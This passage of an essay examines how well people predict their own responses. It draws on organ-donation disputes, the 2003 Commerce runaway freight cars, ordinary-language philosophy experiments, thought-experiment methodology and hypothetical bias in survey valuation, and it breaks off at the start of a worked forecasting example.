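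Baporia also mentions a doctor in India who confessed to hundreds of illegal transplants. He had reportedly drugged some labourers and removed their kidneys after they refused to sell them. This is closer to Thomson's case in one respect, because her young man also refused. But the doctor was supplying wealthy patients through an illegal trade, so his behaviour isn't evidence that anyone would kill a patient simply to save more lives.

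### Disputes over donors in Kentucky

In 2021 TJ Hoover, a Kentucky man who had been unresponsive for days after an overdose, woke up while staff were preparing to remove his organs. Christensen (2026), in *HHS shutting down Kentucky organ procurement group over safety concerns*, reports that hospital staff had worried earlier that day that he was aware and resisting. Natasha Miller, who worked with the organisation arranging the donation, said it nevertheless kept "pushing, pushing, pushing to go". A doctor called off the surgery, and Hoover survived. The organisation has since merged into Network for Hope, which said that staff had followed approved protocols and that people had misrepresented the case.

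The US health department, HHS, examined 351 cases from the same organisation in which donation was authorised but did not go ahead. In July 2025 it reported concerning features in 103 of them, including 73 patients with neurological signs that should have ruled out donation. At least 28 patients may still have been alive when the process of obtaining their organs began. This was suspected because they had no recorded time of cardiac death, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS to reform organ transplant system after investigation finds 'disturbing practices'*. In August 2026 the department moved to shut the organisation down, and the organisation said it would appeal.

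These disputes seem to show hospital staff deciding whether to say "stop" when a life may depend on it, which an experiment can't do. But the investigators examined only donations that did not go ahead, so the 351 cases exclude any in which staff had doubts but kept quiet while surgeons removed the organs. The findings therefore can't show how often people in this position speak up, let alone whether they do so as often as they would have predicted.

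The staff also faced a different problem from Thomson's surgeon, who knows that the man he would kill is healthy. The staff disagreed about whether Hoover was recovering, which is a question of fact, and someone who wanted to continue could sincerely have believed that he had no chance of survival.

HHS ordered the group to adopt a procedure that lets any staff member halt a donation over concerns for the patient's safety. Network for Hope says it has introduced a pause that anyone can call, including relatives, and Kentucky has passed a law requiring one, according to ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026). Wiley had to challenge a visiting surgical team without such a rule. A nurse who predicts that she would speak up needs to know whether her hospital has one.

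### The runaway freight cars at Commerce

The closest real event to Switch took place near Los Angeles on 20 June 2003. Thirty-one freight cars, most of them carrying lumber, rolled out of a siding at Montclair and down the main line towards the city. The official account, the NTSB's *Railroad Accident Brief*, comes from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The cars travelled about 28 miles and reached roughly 95 miles an hour. The railway's dispatchers could change their route by remote control, and had several options:

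| Route | What the managers believed lay ahead |
|---|---|
| Branch line | A crossing used by passenger trains and fast freight trains |
| Main track 1 | A passenger train |
| Main track 2 | A 93-car train carrying hazardous materials |
| Main track 3 | A railway crew, with a fuel depot nearby |
| House Track 4 | An empty side track in Commerce, near people's homes |

The chief dispatcher chose the side track, which trains were supposed to enter at no more than 15 miles an hour. Twenty-eight of the cars derailed, destroying three homes and damaging five others. Thirteen people had minor injuries, and nobody died.

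In Switch, the bystander knows exactly who will die on each track. The dispatchers at first expected the cars to stop by themselves, because they didn't know that the line ran downhill. They believed that the passenger train was about 2 miles beyond Commerce, when it was about 13 miles away. They spent most of the 17 minutes between the first warning and the decision finding out what was happening. They also had an option that Thomson's bystander doesn't have, because an engineer asked whether he should chase the cars with his locomotives. The chief dispatcher chose to wait and later explained that he had feared a collision.

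People also disagreed afterwards about what the choice had been. The NTSB found that managers knew the cars would probably derail as they entered the side track. A railway official told the Associated Press that nobody had believed the cars would derail there, and that the railway had expected them to derail four miles further on. The mayor of Commerce, quoted in the Sun Journal, said there was a rail yard less than a mile away where no one lived. If he was right, the dispatchers had missed another option, of the kind that hypothetical cases rule out by stipulation.

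The dispatchers' role was different too. They worked for the company whose cars had escaped, which makes them more like Foot's tram driver than a passer-by. They made the decision together, and a superintendent approved it. The NTSB blamed the crews who had failed to secure the cars and the company for not enforcing its rules, rather than the decision to divert the cars.

When the chief dispatcher decided where to send the cars, he spoke as if he had no choice: "We're gonna go into Track 4, there's no place else to go." Someone who imagines standing at the switch may correctly predict that she would divert the trolley, but she probably expects to talk about saving more lives. The dispatchers had not told local authorities that the cars were coming, and Luis Vasquez, who lived beside the track, told Bridges (2003) that the decision "may have been right for them, but not for me".

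Before these events, nobody had asked the dispatchers, Wiley or the staff in Kentucky what they would do, so we can't tell how well they would have predicted their own actions. Researchers could learn more about Switch from the drills for runaway cars that the railway company introduced after the accident. They could ask dispatchers what they would do, then compare the answers with the dispatchers' decisions in a drill. The dispatchers would know that no one was in danger, but they would be doing their own job with realistic, incomplete information. Transplant has no equivalent, because hospitals have no reason to rehearse killing a patient.

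## Do philosophers' verdicts depend on predicting themselves?

Nobody can stage Transplant to check whether a reader who says "I would say no" is right about herself. This is a problem for philosophy only if philosophers' arguments depend on such predictions being true. Some philosophers have described their work in ways that suggest their arguments do. Others insist that they are judging the surgeon, and that their own likely behaviour is irrelevant.

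### "What we should say when"

J. L. Austin, who imagined the exploding goldfinch, recommended that philosophers examine what we should say in different situations ("what we should say when"). In the English of his day, "we should say" could mean "we would say" or "we ought to say", so it is unclear whether he was predicting people's speech or stating a rule for it.

His most famous example concerns "by mistake" and "by accident". You and your neighbour keep donkeys in the same field, and you decide to shoot yours. In one story, you take aim, fire, and find that the dead animal is your neighbour's. In the other, you aim at your own donkey, but the animals move as you fire and you hit your neighbour's. Philosophers who discuss the stories generally agree that the first shooting was a mistake and the second an accident. Austin described such agreement as a kind of experimental data, which philosophers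 explain by working out what the words mean.

In *Must We Measure What We Mean?*, Hansen recounts how the American philosopher Benson Mates challenged this method at a meeting in 1957 and in print the next year, asking how anyone could verify such claims. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had written that people ordinarily call an action voluntary or involuntary only if it ought not to be done, whereas Austin wrote that we may make a gift voluntarily. If two Oxford professors could not agree, Mates thought, they had little hope of speaking for everyone else. He proposed both observing how people use a word and asking them what they mean by it, and warned that the results might conflict.

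Hansen gives examples of such conflicts from the American linguist William Labov. Some Philadelphians told Labov that they never used "anymore" to mean "nowadays", then said things like "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore?" A mother and daughter in New York ridiculed a recorded speaker for dropping an *r* and insisted that they always pronounced theirs. When Labov played back their interview, full of dropped *r*s, they were "disheartened in a way that was painful to see". These speakers were wrong about their everyday speech, which involved none of the fear or embarrassment that might explain a wrong prediction about a job interview.

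The American philosopher Stanley Cavell replied to Mates at the 1957 meeting that native speakers don't normally need evidence of what people say in their language, because "they are the source of such evidence". Someone who says "I gave it voluntarily" doesn't first check whether English speakers talk that way. Jerry Fodor and Jerrold Katz objected in 1963 that Cavell had confused speaking a language with describing it. Their distinction fits the mother in New York. Her dropped *r*s are evidence of how New Yorkers speak, but her belief that she never drops them is a false description of her own speech.

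Schwenkler, in *Knowledge of Language as Self-Knowledge*, defends a more modest version of Cavell's view by comparing speakers' knowledge of what they say to people's knowledge of what they are doing. A woman who is lifting her arm normally knows this without looking. She can still be wrong, for instance if someone has tied the arm down, and anyone watching could correct her. Cavell likewise thought it would be extraordinary, but not impossible, for speakers to be wrong often about what they say.

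He was wrong to claim that when we ask whether an action is voluntary, we imply that there is something fishy about it. Schwenkler found counterexamples in a large collection of British English, including remarks about voluntary work and beetles that involuntarily carry pollen between flowers. Readers can accept these without a survey because they recognise that they might have said the same. So speakers seem to be good at recognising a normal sentence when they meet one, but worse at predicting which sentences they would use.

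### Austin's examples in an experiment

Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language philosophy*, put three of Austin's examples to about 600 people online. Each person read one story and chose which of two phrases described it better. Of the 118 who read about shooting the wrong donkey, 81 percent chose "by mistake", but only 47 percent of the 123 who read about the donkeys moving chose "by accident". People were much more likely to choose "by accident" when the donkeys moved than when the wrong donkey was shot, which supports Austin's view that the phrases differ in meaning. But he also said that "everybody" would agree after a story or two, and about half of those who read about the donkeys moving chose "by mistake", the phrase that philosophers reject. Philosophers usually read the two stories together, and perhaps the contrast makes the answer seem more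 obvious.

In another of Austin's stories, an official hurrying to a riot in India finds a child's go-cart in the road and drives over it rather than stop to move it. Austin said the official did this deliberately but not intentionally, since crushing the go-cart was not part of what he intended. In the last story, a boy in an armchair makes steering movements and engine noises. Austin said that the boy is "pretending to be driving a racing-car" but is hardly "pretending to drive" one, because he would need a real car for that.

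Hansen and Chemla gave some people each story with Austin's explanation, some with an equally confident explanation of the opposite view, and some with no explanation. The table shows how many chose Austin's phrase:

| Austin's phrase | With his explanation | With the opposite explanation | With no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove over the go-cart "deliberately" | 86% | 8% | 46% |
| "Pretending to be driving" | 75% | 3% | 16% |

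The participants earned five cents each and may have taken the explanations as instructions. That can't explain the last column, where people were evenly split over the go-cart and mostly disagreed with Austin about the racing car. He had written that he felt "little doubt" about the go-cart. Hansen and Chemla accept that people in 1950s Oxford may have spoken differently, but they found that their own responses also shifted with the explanation. A reader who agrees with Austin after reading his reasons therefore can't easily tell what she would have said without them.

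### Rules, proposals and ideal speakers

Defenders of Austin's method can reply that he wasn't predicting what people would choose in a survey. The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1969 that an answer to "What would we say if…?" is "not a prediction about future verbal behavior". He compared it to knowing that a baseball player who hits the ball runs to first base. Someone who knows the rules can say this without predicting that no confused player will ever run to third. But people can learn a rule wrongly, as Hansen illustrates by citing a man who has always misapplied the word "arthritis". Even someone who knows her own rules needs evidence that others follow them too.

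In *No Picnic*, Sandis (2021) uses a similar defence against experimental philosophers, who test philosophical claims by surveying the public. He says a poll can show how most people use a phrase, but not whether they use it correctly. For example, many people say that something "begs the question" when they mean that it raises one. In his view, fluent speakers correct one another by pointing out uses that somebody has overlooked, as others did when Ryle and Cavell went wrong about "voluntary". This is a sensible way to find a counterexample, but it is less helpful with the go-cart, where two fluent speakers could disagree without either having overlooked anything.

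Hansen thinks Cavell's claims about what "we say" are partly proposals. If a mother tells her son "We send thank-you cards in this family," he can't refute her by showing that they usually forget, although he can say it isn't for her to decide. On this reading, Austin was recommending a useful distinction between "deliberately" and "intentionally," and he succeeds if his readers adopt it. Sandis objects that Cavell denied that philosophers were creating new rules. In the experiment, the opposite proposal persuaded 92 percent of the people who read it, so persuading readers is weak evidence that they were already making the distinction.

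In *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy* (2007), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argued that claims about what "we would say" predict how competent speakers would respond if they considered the case in good enough conditions and were influenced only by what the words mean. A quick survey therefore can't refute such claims. He thought philosophers should check them by discussing cases with people, so that they can find out whether someone has misunderstood.

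Whether this makes the claims untestable depends on how Kauppinen defines the conditions. If a competent speaker is just someone who gives the right answer, no response could count against the claim. But researchers could say in advance that a competent speaker must understand the story, have plenty of time and be able to explain her answer. No real conditions will be ideal, so a philosopher could still blame them for an unwelcome result. Physicists have the same problem with claims about frictionless surfaces, so they check whether their results get closer to the prediction as friction falls. If Kauppinen is right, people's answers should likewise move towards the philosopher's as conditions improve. One early result is discouraging, because asking people to reflect didn't reduce the effect of case order on their answers. But a pause in a questionnaire is much less than the discussion he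 had in mind.

His claim is also very different from the self-predictions that psychologists have tested. A surgeon who can't bring herself to say "no" to a patient's wife is responding to more than the meanings of words, so her silence isn't evidence against his claim.

### Judging the case instead of oneself

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson doesn't think philosophers need to make claims about what anyone would say. His main example concerns the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman glances at a station clock that reads 8:28 and believes that it is 8:28. She has a good reason for her belief, but she is right only because the clock stopped exactly a day earlier. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time. After Edmund Gettier published two cases of this kind in 1963, most philosophers gave up the theory.

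Williamson (2005), in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, argues that we evaluate such examples with our ordinary ability to judge what would be true if something else were. *Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007), a seminar handout on his view, defines the terms for a formal version of Gettier's argument. In plain words, the argument is:

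1. Someone could be in the situation that the story describes.
2. If someone were, she would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. So it is possible to have a justified true belief without knowledge.

Like many self-predictions, the second step is a counterfactual, and judging it takes imagination. But it is about the woman at the station, so it would still be true if the philosopher judging it were sure to panic in railway stations. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), Williamson also rejects the idea that a philosopher's evidence consists of facts about what she is inclined to judge. On his view, the evidence is the fact that the woman doesn't know the time.

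Williamson sometimes replaced the imagined case with a real one. He began a lecture by apologising for not using PowerPoint, saying that his only attempt at using it had been a disaster. His listeners had no reason to doubt him, so they justifiably believed that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation. This was true, but only because he had never given one at all. When he told them so, they could see, without imagining anything, that they had held a justified true belief that wasn't knowledge.

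Ichikawa and Jarvis (2007) object that Williamson makes the verdict depend on accidental facts about the world. Suppose that the only person who ever looked at a stopped clock at the right moment had also just heard the time on the radio. She would know the time, so the second step would be false as stated, but nobody would think the example had failed. They suggest that we judge what is true in the story, just as readers know that Sherlock Holmes has lungs even if no story mentions them. Geddes, in *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, discusses a related puzzle. We talk about an invented person's knowledge just as we would talk about a real person's, though there is nobody for our judgement to be about. These philosophers disagree about what a verdict means, but none of them treats it as a prediction about the person who gives it.

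An argument from Transplant can have the same form as Gettier's. A surgeon could be in the position Transplant describes. If she killed the young man, she would save more lives than she could in any other way, and she would act wrongly. So an act can save the most lives and still be wrong. The experiments in which people mispredicted their own behaviour don't directly undermine the verdict that she would act wrongly.

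Finding a real case to replace Transplant is much harder than staging a lecture. The philosopher only has to judge the killing, so in principle she could use one that somebody else had committed, but no real killing would meet all of Thomson's stipulations. In a passage quoted in Klampfer's *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics* (2018), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan prefers invented cases because real ones bring in distracting details. An author can describe two people who make the same movements with the same results and differ only in whether they intended the harm.

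Verdicts about knowledge have therefore held up in a test that can't be run on verdicts about Transplant. People who deny that the woman at the station knows the time can find themselves in a similar position and say the same about themselves. The closest moral test was less reassuring, because people judged a real loss of quiz winnings differently from one they read about. People who condemn the surgeon in the story might be less sure about a real surgeon, even if they only read about her in a newspaper.

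Klampfer doubts that verdicts on invented moral cases are evidence of anything except how people think. We treat answers to a poll on whether torturing a suspected terrorist can be justified as information about public opinion, yet when a philosopher asks the same thing in a story about a ticking bomb, we are supposed to treat the answers as evidence about torture. Cohnitz (2020), in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*, offers the partial reply that philosophers usually give reasons for their verdicts, and readers can assess those reasons without considering how strongly anyone feels. This reply doesn't help a philosopher whose only reason is that the act strikes her as wrong.

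### Arguments that do need a prediction

A few famous philosophical cases depend on what people would do. In Plato's *Republic*, one speaker describes a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and claims that nobody who had one would remain just. This is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be as wrong as the psychiatrists' predictions about Milgram's experiment. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, and asked whether we would plug in. He expected us to refuse, and inferred that we care about more than our experiences. If most people who imagine refusing would in fact plug in to a real machine, his argument would be weaker. He could then defend it with a verdict instead of a prediction, by claiming that plugging in would be a mistake.

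Cohnitz mentions moral theories on which people should decide whether an act is permissible by imagining how everyone affected would evaluate its consequences. Such a theory is useful only if people can predict these evaluations, and he thinks psychological research makes it very unlikely that they can. The survey on sexual harassment supports his view, since women who only imagined being harassed overestimated how strongly they would want justice.

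### Kamm and Kahneman

Frances Kamm, known for her detailed work on trolley cases, describes her method in the interview *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality* (Voorhoeve 2009). She has no considered judgement about a case until she can picture it, and says "I have to deeply imagine myself in a certain situation". She wants to know, for example, whether the side track loops back towards the five people. She first judges what she should do, then asks herself why she reached that judgement, until her "inner eye" settles on one factor.

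Kamm puts herself in the scene, but she asks what she should do there, so her answer is still a verdict. She doesn't seem to be predicting her verdicts either, because some of them surprise her. She once considered whether to give an organ to a janitor or to a doctor who would go on to save five lives. She thought the doctor should have no priority, which fitted the principle that we must not treat people merely as means. Then she imagined having several organs, with two patients on her side of a river and five on the other. One of the two would become strong enough after a transplant to cross the river, so the other organs could reach the five. Kamm found that she thought it permissible to favour this patient, although doing so seemed to her to violate the principle. If someone had described the case quickly and asked what she would say, she might well have applied the principle and mispredicted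 her verdict.

In *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (Voorhoeve 2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman replies that Kamm may know what she judges but can't know what caused the judgement. He describes an experiment in which people decided how much compensation to award a man who was shot in the arm during a robbery. Some read that he was in his regular shop, and others that he was in a different shop because his usual one was closed. The two groups' median awards differed by $100,000. People feel sorrier for someone who was in the wrong place by chance, yet they don't think this is a good reason to give him more money. Kahneman also mentions people who open a window because a hypnotist told them to, then explain that the room felt warm. He thinks Kamm's confidence about her reasons is very much like theirs.

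Voorhoeve answers that hypnosis shows only that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons. Kamm can also check her reasons by varying the case and seeing whether the factor she identified makes the same difference elsewhere. Kahneman thinks this creates a new problem. In ordinary life, people meet moral problems one at a time, but a philosopher always has at least two cases in mind, so she may lose sight of how each would look alone. In one of his studies, people who judged a case of business fraud by itself recommended different punishments from people who compared fraud with physical injury, since a shocking fraud can seem less serious next to an assault.

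But as Voorhoeve points out, Kahneman's examples make comparing cases look better than judging each one separately. Anyone who saw both versions of the robbery would notice that the choice of shop doesn't matter and would award the same amount in both. Kahneman partly agrees that comparing cases gives people a better chance of being consistent. He still worries about imposing rules on people who will see only one case at a time and may find the philosopher's distinctions irrelevant.

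Voorhoeve's defence seems right where people reject the factor that influenced them. It is less convincing about Switch, which people rate lower after reading about pushing the man. Comparing the cases shows them that their two verdicts may be inconsistent, but not which one to change. Someone who wants to know what she would think at a real switch should probably consider that case by itself, because that is how she would face it.

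The two men also disagree about Footbridge, and their exchange shows how easily people confuse verdicts with predictions. Kahneman finds pushing the man deeply repugnant but doesn't believe that any sensible rule explains why. He says a moral system that approved of pushing would not be viable, which he calls "a sociological and psychological prediction". Voorhoeve replies that he wants to know whether pushing is permissible, regardless of whether people would accept it. He argues that if Kahneman sees no relevant difference from Switch and thinks the trolley should be diverted there, he should conclude that he ought to overcome his repugnance and push. Kahneman refuses, because his reaction to the case is stronger than his belief in any general theory. He admits that his position is inconsistent and says full consistency is impossible.

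### When a mismatch counts against a verdict

Suppose a woman judges that job applicants should refuse to answer harassing questions, and then answers one herself. If she still thinks she should have refused, her behaviour is no evidence against her verdict. As critics of the mouse experiment pointed out, people don't always do what they judge to be right.

Kamm thinks conduct can at least show what someone really believes. Some philosophers say that keeping $1,000 that could save a stranger's life is as bad as killing someone. When asked why they keep the money, they say they are weak. Kamm replies that nobody who had killed a person for $1,000 would offer that excuse. She concludes that something is wrong either with the theory or with the people who defend it. Her argument is stronger evidence that they don't believe the theory than that the theory is false, because people can fail to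 believe something true. She also says that widespread agreement doesn't make a moral judgement correct, and the same must be true of widespread behaviour.

The case is harder to interpret if the woman's verdict changes too, and while the interviewer waits she comes to believe that answering is right. Fear may have distorted her judgement, or she may have noticed a reason that the description left out, such as how badly she needs the job or how little a refusal would achieve.

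Researchers could try to separate these explanations by adding the reason to the description and asking calm people whether she should answer. If they also come to think she should, the original description probably left out something important. There is some support for this in the responses of the women who thought better of an applicant like Karen after imagining how much they wanted the job, though they were rating her rather than saying what she ought to have done.

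Researchers could also frighten people without giving them any information relevant to the case, for example by showing them a horror film. If the film made people more likely to say that the applicant should answer, fear itself would be influencing their verdict. If the film had no effect but the added facts did, we would have reason to trust the verdict that the woman reached in the interview.

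Asking her again a month later would help only partly. If she goes back to her first view, fear probably explains the change, but if she doesn't, she may only be defending what she did. Asking somebody who watched the interview would also be useful, since an observer would know most of the same facts and have nothing to excuse.

Finally, someone could tell her what seems to have changed her mind and ask whether she accepts it as a reason. People reject the choice of shop as a reason for higher compensation once they see its influence. This test isn't always decisive. Kahneman rejects what he takes to be the cause of his verdict on Footbridge but keeps the verdict.

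At least two things could lead the surgeon to think that she is permitted to kill the young man. One is that she finds him smug, which she would surely not accept as a reason if someone pointed it out. Another is that she has cared for the five patients for months. She might say that a doctor owes more to people she has promised to treat, and a calm reader could take that seriously. But the young man came to the same clinic for a check-up, so he is also her patient.

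## What makes people better at predicting their own responses?

Economists have probably compared imagined and actual responses more often than anyone else, because governments sometimes need to value things that nobody sells. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, for example, lawyers had to work out what it was worth to clean the water and protect the wildlife. Economists can ask people what they would pay for this, but people may say much more than they would really pay, so economists have tried many ways of correcting the answers. Psychologists have tested a few methods that people can use on their own.

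### What people say they would pay

Economists often express hypothetical bias as a ratio. Suppose 100 people say they would pay an average of $40 for an electric juicer, while 100 similar people who really have to pay offer an average of $20. The ratio is 40 divided by 20, or 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias. The people who bid to avoid eating pigs' feet and wasabi had a ratio of about 0.85, because they offered less when the payment was hypothetical than when it was real.

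Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), collected 83 ratios of hypothetical to actual payments from 28 studies. The mean was 2.60 and the median was 1.35, with ratios ranging from 0.76 to 25.08. Ten very large ratios, averaging 10.3, account for most of the gap between the mean and the median. The other 73 averaged 1.54. Saying that people overstate what they would pay "by a factor of two or three" may therefore make a typical survey seem much less accurate than it is.

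In an influential meta-analysis, John List and Craig Gallet (2001) put the average exaggeration at a factor of about three. They also concluded that people exaggerate more when asked what payment they would accept for something than when asked what they would pay for it. Murphy and colleagues found that the second conclusion rested on eight observations, two of them extreme values from a single study that had measured real and imagined amounts in different ways.

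Later estimates put the overstatement below threefold. Penn and Hu combined 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), and Crane reports in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018) that the average overstatement was almost twofold. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also reports a factor of two, from 462 observations. People have more practice at deciding what to pay for ordinary consumer goods, such as coffee, than for a cleaner coastline. For ordinary consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of only 21 percent in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2019), though it was larger for expensive and specialised products.

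Dividing every answer by two would often make the estimates worse. If people in a survey say they would pay 1.35 times what they actually would, halving their answers gives only about 68 percent of the true amount. Murphy and colleagues found that this ratio varied with the amount stated, from about 1 at $10 to about 2 at $32.50. Part of this pattern is probably automatic, because exaggerating more means naming a larger sum.

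### Correcting the answers

The most popular correction is a short script that economists call cheap talk, which Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor introduced in 1999. Before asking what people would pay, the researcher tells them that others have overstated the amount in similar surveys, suggests why, and asks them to answer as if the payment were real. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) collects scripts from 172 articles. One script describes a product that 80 percent of people said they would buy but only 43 percent bought. Several others include a reminder that it is "easy to be generous when you do not really have to pay".

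According to Crane, such scripts removed 41 percent of the gap between imagined and real payments. In the juicer example, the average answer would fall by about 20 percent, from $40 to about $32, which is still $12 too high. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) reports that the script also lowered stated amounts by about 20 percent across 67 studies.

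Individual tests are less consistent. Xhakollari and colleagues examined twelve closely and found that the script worked in three, had mixed results in four, and failed in five. But in at least one of the five there was nothing to correct, because people shopping for mandarin oranges made much the same choices with real and imaginary money. In another, about extending a local trail, the researcher suspected that people hadn't exaggerated in the first place. This fits Penn and Hu's finding that the script works better when the bias is larger.

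Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. In several tests, researchers gave the script to half the participants and checked whether that half offered less than the other half, but nobody actually bought anything. A warning that people offer too much will probably make them offer less, even if their answers would have been accurate without it. The scripts in the twelve tests ran from 36 to 392 words, and their length made no clear difference to whether they worked.

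Another correction counts a yes only when the person is fairly certain of it. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would buy the juicer for $30. The researcher asks those 60 how certain they are, from 1 to 10, and 35 give a rating of at least 8. She keeps those as yes and counts the other 25 as no. If 33 people would really have bought it, the correction reduces her overestimate from 27 people to 2. Crane reports that certainty questions removed 99 percent of the gap on average.

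That average doesn't mean a researcher can expect to be within one percent in her own survey. She has to choose a cut-off, and if she had chosen 6 or 10 in this example, her estimate might have been far off. The best way to choose it is to compare answers with real purchases, but someone who could observe those would have little need for the survey.

Researchers can also tell people that their answers may decide a real outcome. A town might announce that it will use the survey to decide whether to build a trail and raise everyone's taxes to pay for it. People who say yes may then have to pay, so they have a reason to consider whether they want to. Crane gives a reduction of 95 percent for this method, though she describes it more mildly, as stressing how important and valuable honest answers are. The method should work only if people believe that the survey matters. It can backfire if they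 expect someone else to pay, since saying yes could then get them the trail for free.

Some researchers ask people to swear an oath to answer truthfully. Xhakollari and colleagues list this among the available corrections, but Crane gives no figure for it. An oath could stop people from exaggerating to please an interviewer. It should do less for someone who is sincerely wrong about herself, like the New York mother who dropped her *r*s and would presumably have sworn that she always pronounced them.

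In all nine studies in which Murphy and colleagues could directly compare corrected and uncorrected answers, the correction lowered the average ratio, and the median fell from 2.66 to 1.18. This is good evidence that corrections can help when people promise too much money. But the warning script and the recoding of uncertain answers are both meant for cases where people say yes too often. More students pressed the button to spare five mice than had imagined pressing it, so recoding some of the imagined yeses as noes would have made that prediction worse.

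### Swiss voters and German employers

People can misjudge how often they would say yes and still be right about what would influence them. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities voted on whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and cast a secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities.

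The survey described invented applicants who differed in sex, age, country of origin, education, years in Switzerland, command of German, and how well they had integrated. In the real votes, origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. People could easily have hidden such a preference in a survey.

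The researchers randomly gave each person one of five formats. The formats showed either one applicant at a time or two, described in a short paragraph or in a table like a CV. In four formats people could accept or reject each applicant, but in the fifth they had to choose one of each pair. The errors below are the differences between how much each characteristic mattered in the survey and in the votes.

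| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | People who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants, table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |

The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflets, but people who answered in this format showed no reliable preference between countries of origin, so it did not reproduce the main result. When people saw two applicants in a table, the penalty for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was almost exactly as large as in the votes.

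Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired formats worked better because people paid more attention. Anyone who accepts every applicant without reading the details treats Turkish and Dutch applicants alike, which shrinks the measured difference. For example, if people who read the details reject Turkish applicants 40 percentage points more often than Dutch ones, the overall difference is about 18 points when these readers make up 44 percent of the sample, but about 11 when they make up 28 percent.

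The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. People in the paired formats judged ten pairs instead of ten individuals, so they had twice as many chances to reject somebody. They spent only about 60 percent more time on the task, so they spent less time on each applicant. Perhaps seeing two applicants together made their differences easier to notice.

Even the best format implied that voters would reject 21 percent of applicants, when they actually rejected 37 percent. The survey could have shown which applicants were more likely to be rejected, but not how many would be.

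The researchers also gave the forced-choice format to students and staff at a university in Zurich. Their answers were much further from the real votes, with an average error of 7 points and no penalty for Turkish applicants. The students and staff may still have been right about themselves, since nobody knows how they would have voted. The main analysis used only people aged 30 or over who said they had taken part in such votes, so its respondents were answering a question they had faced before.

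In a later study of hiring, experience wasn't enough to make employers good at predicting their own responses. Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships for *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. Applicants with Turkish names were 7 percentage points less likely to get an invitation. Eight weeks later, the researchers asked the same employers to judge very similar applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. Turkish names made no difference in the survey.

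The survey was also misleading about applicants who had dropped out of university. Employers said they would invite them 5 percentage points less often than applicants who had never enrolled, but in reality they invited them slightly more often, though that difference could easily be chance. The overall invitation rates were fairly close, at 59 percent in the survey and 54 percent in reality. The German survey was therefore nearly right about the overall rate but wrong about which traits mattered, the reverse of the Swiss survey.

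Forster and Neugebauer expected more accurate answers from employers who took more time, or who scored low on a test of the tendency to give answers that make them look good, but neither group was more accurate. The employers had seen all eight of their applicants on one page before making a final choice, so a side-by-side comparison doesn't guarantee a realistic answer. Some may have sincerely believed that a name would not affect them.

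### Asking someone who has been there

To predict their own response, people can start with how often others in the same situation have given that response. If the students in Epley and Dunning's daffodil study had predicted for themselves what they predicted for others, their average error would have fallen from 40 percentage points to 13. A count of what people did is better still, because guesses about others can also be badly wrong, as those of Milgram's psychiatrists were.

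She can also ask someone who has had the experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this with five-minute speed dates. Some women saw a man's photograph and a profile he had written, then predicted how much they would enjoy meeting him. Others made the prediction knowing only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The other woman's report halved the average error, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Thirty-three women took part, but the result is based on 25 of them, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men had no report to use.

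In the other experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and were then told that it revealed an unflattering personality type. Before getting this result, half read descriptions of the possible types and predicted how each result would make them feel. The others made their predictions knowing only how one earlier student had felt on receiving the unflattering result, and their predictions were 63 percent closer to how they later felt.

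Few people trust this method. Three quarters of the women thought they would have predicted their date better from the profile, and 84 percent said they would prefer a profile for a future date. Gilbert thinks people exaggerate how much their feelings differ from other people's. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that he accepts that asking others works poorly when reactions vary widely.

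Outside a laboratory, people nearly always know something about the event as well. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, asked 591 people without close experience of kidney disease to imagine having had it for a year and predict their happiness. Patients had rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average. People who knew only this rating came closest to it, but still predicted less happiness than the patients reported. People who also read about dialysis gave lower predictions, and those who read only about dialysis gave the lowest. Walsh and Ayton couldn't check what these people would have felt, so they had to assume that the patients' average was a good guide.

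These experiments are about feelings, so someone who wants to know whether she would object to an insult should ask other people what they said and when, not only how they felt. If possible, she should also ask a witness, because people may remember themselves as braver than they were.

### A forecast for one meeting

Suppose Nadia first guesses that there is an 80 percent chance she would object if a colleague insulted someone in a meeting. The numbers in this example are invented to show how she could improve her guess.

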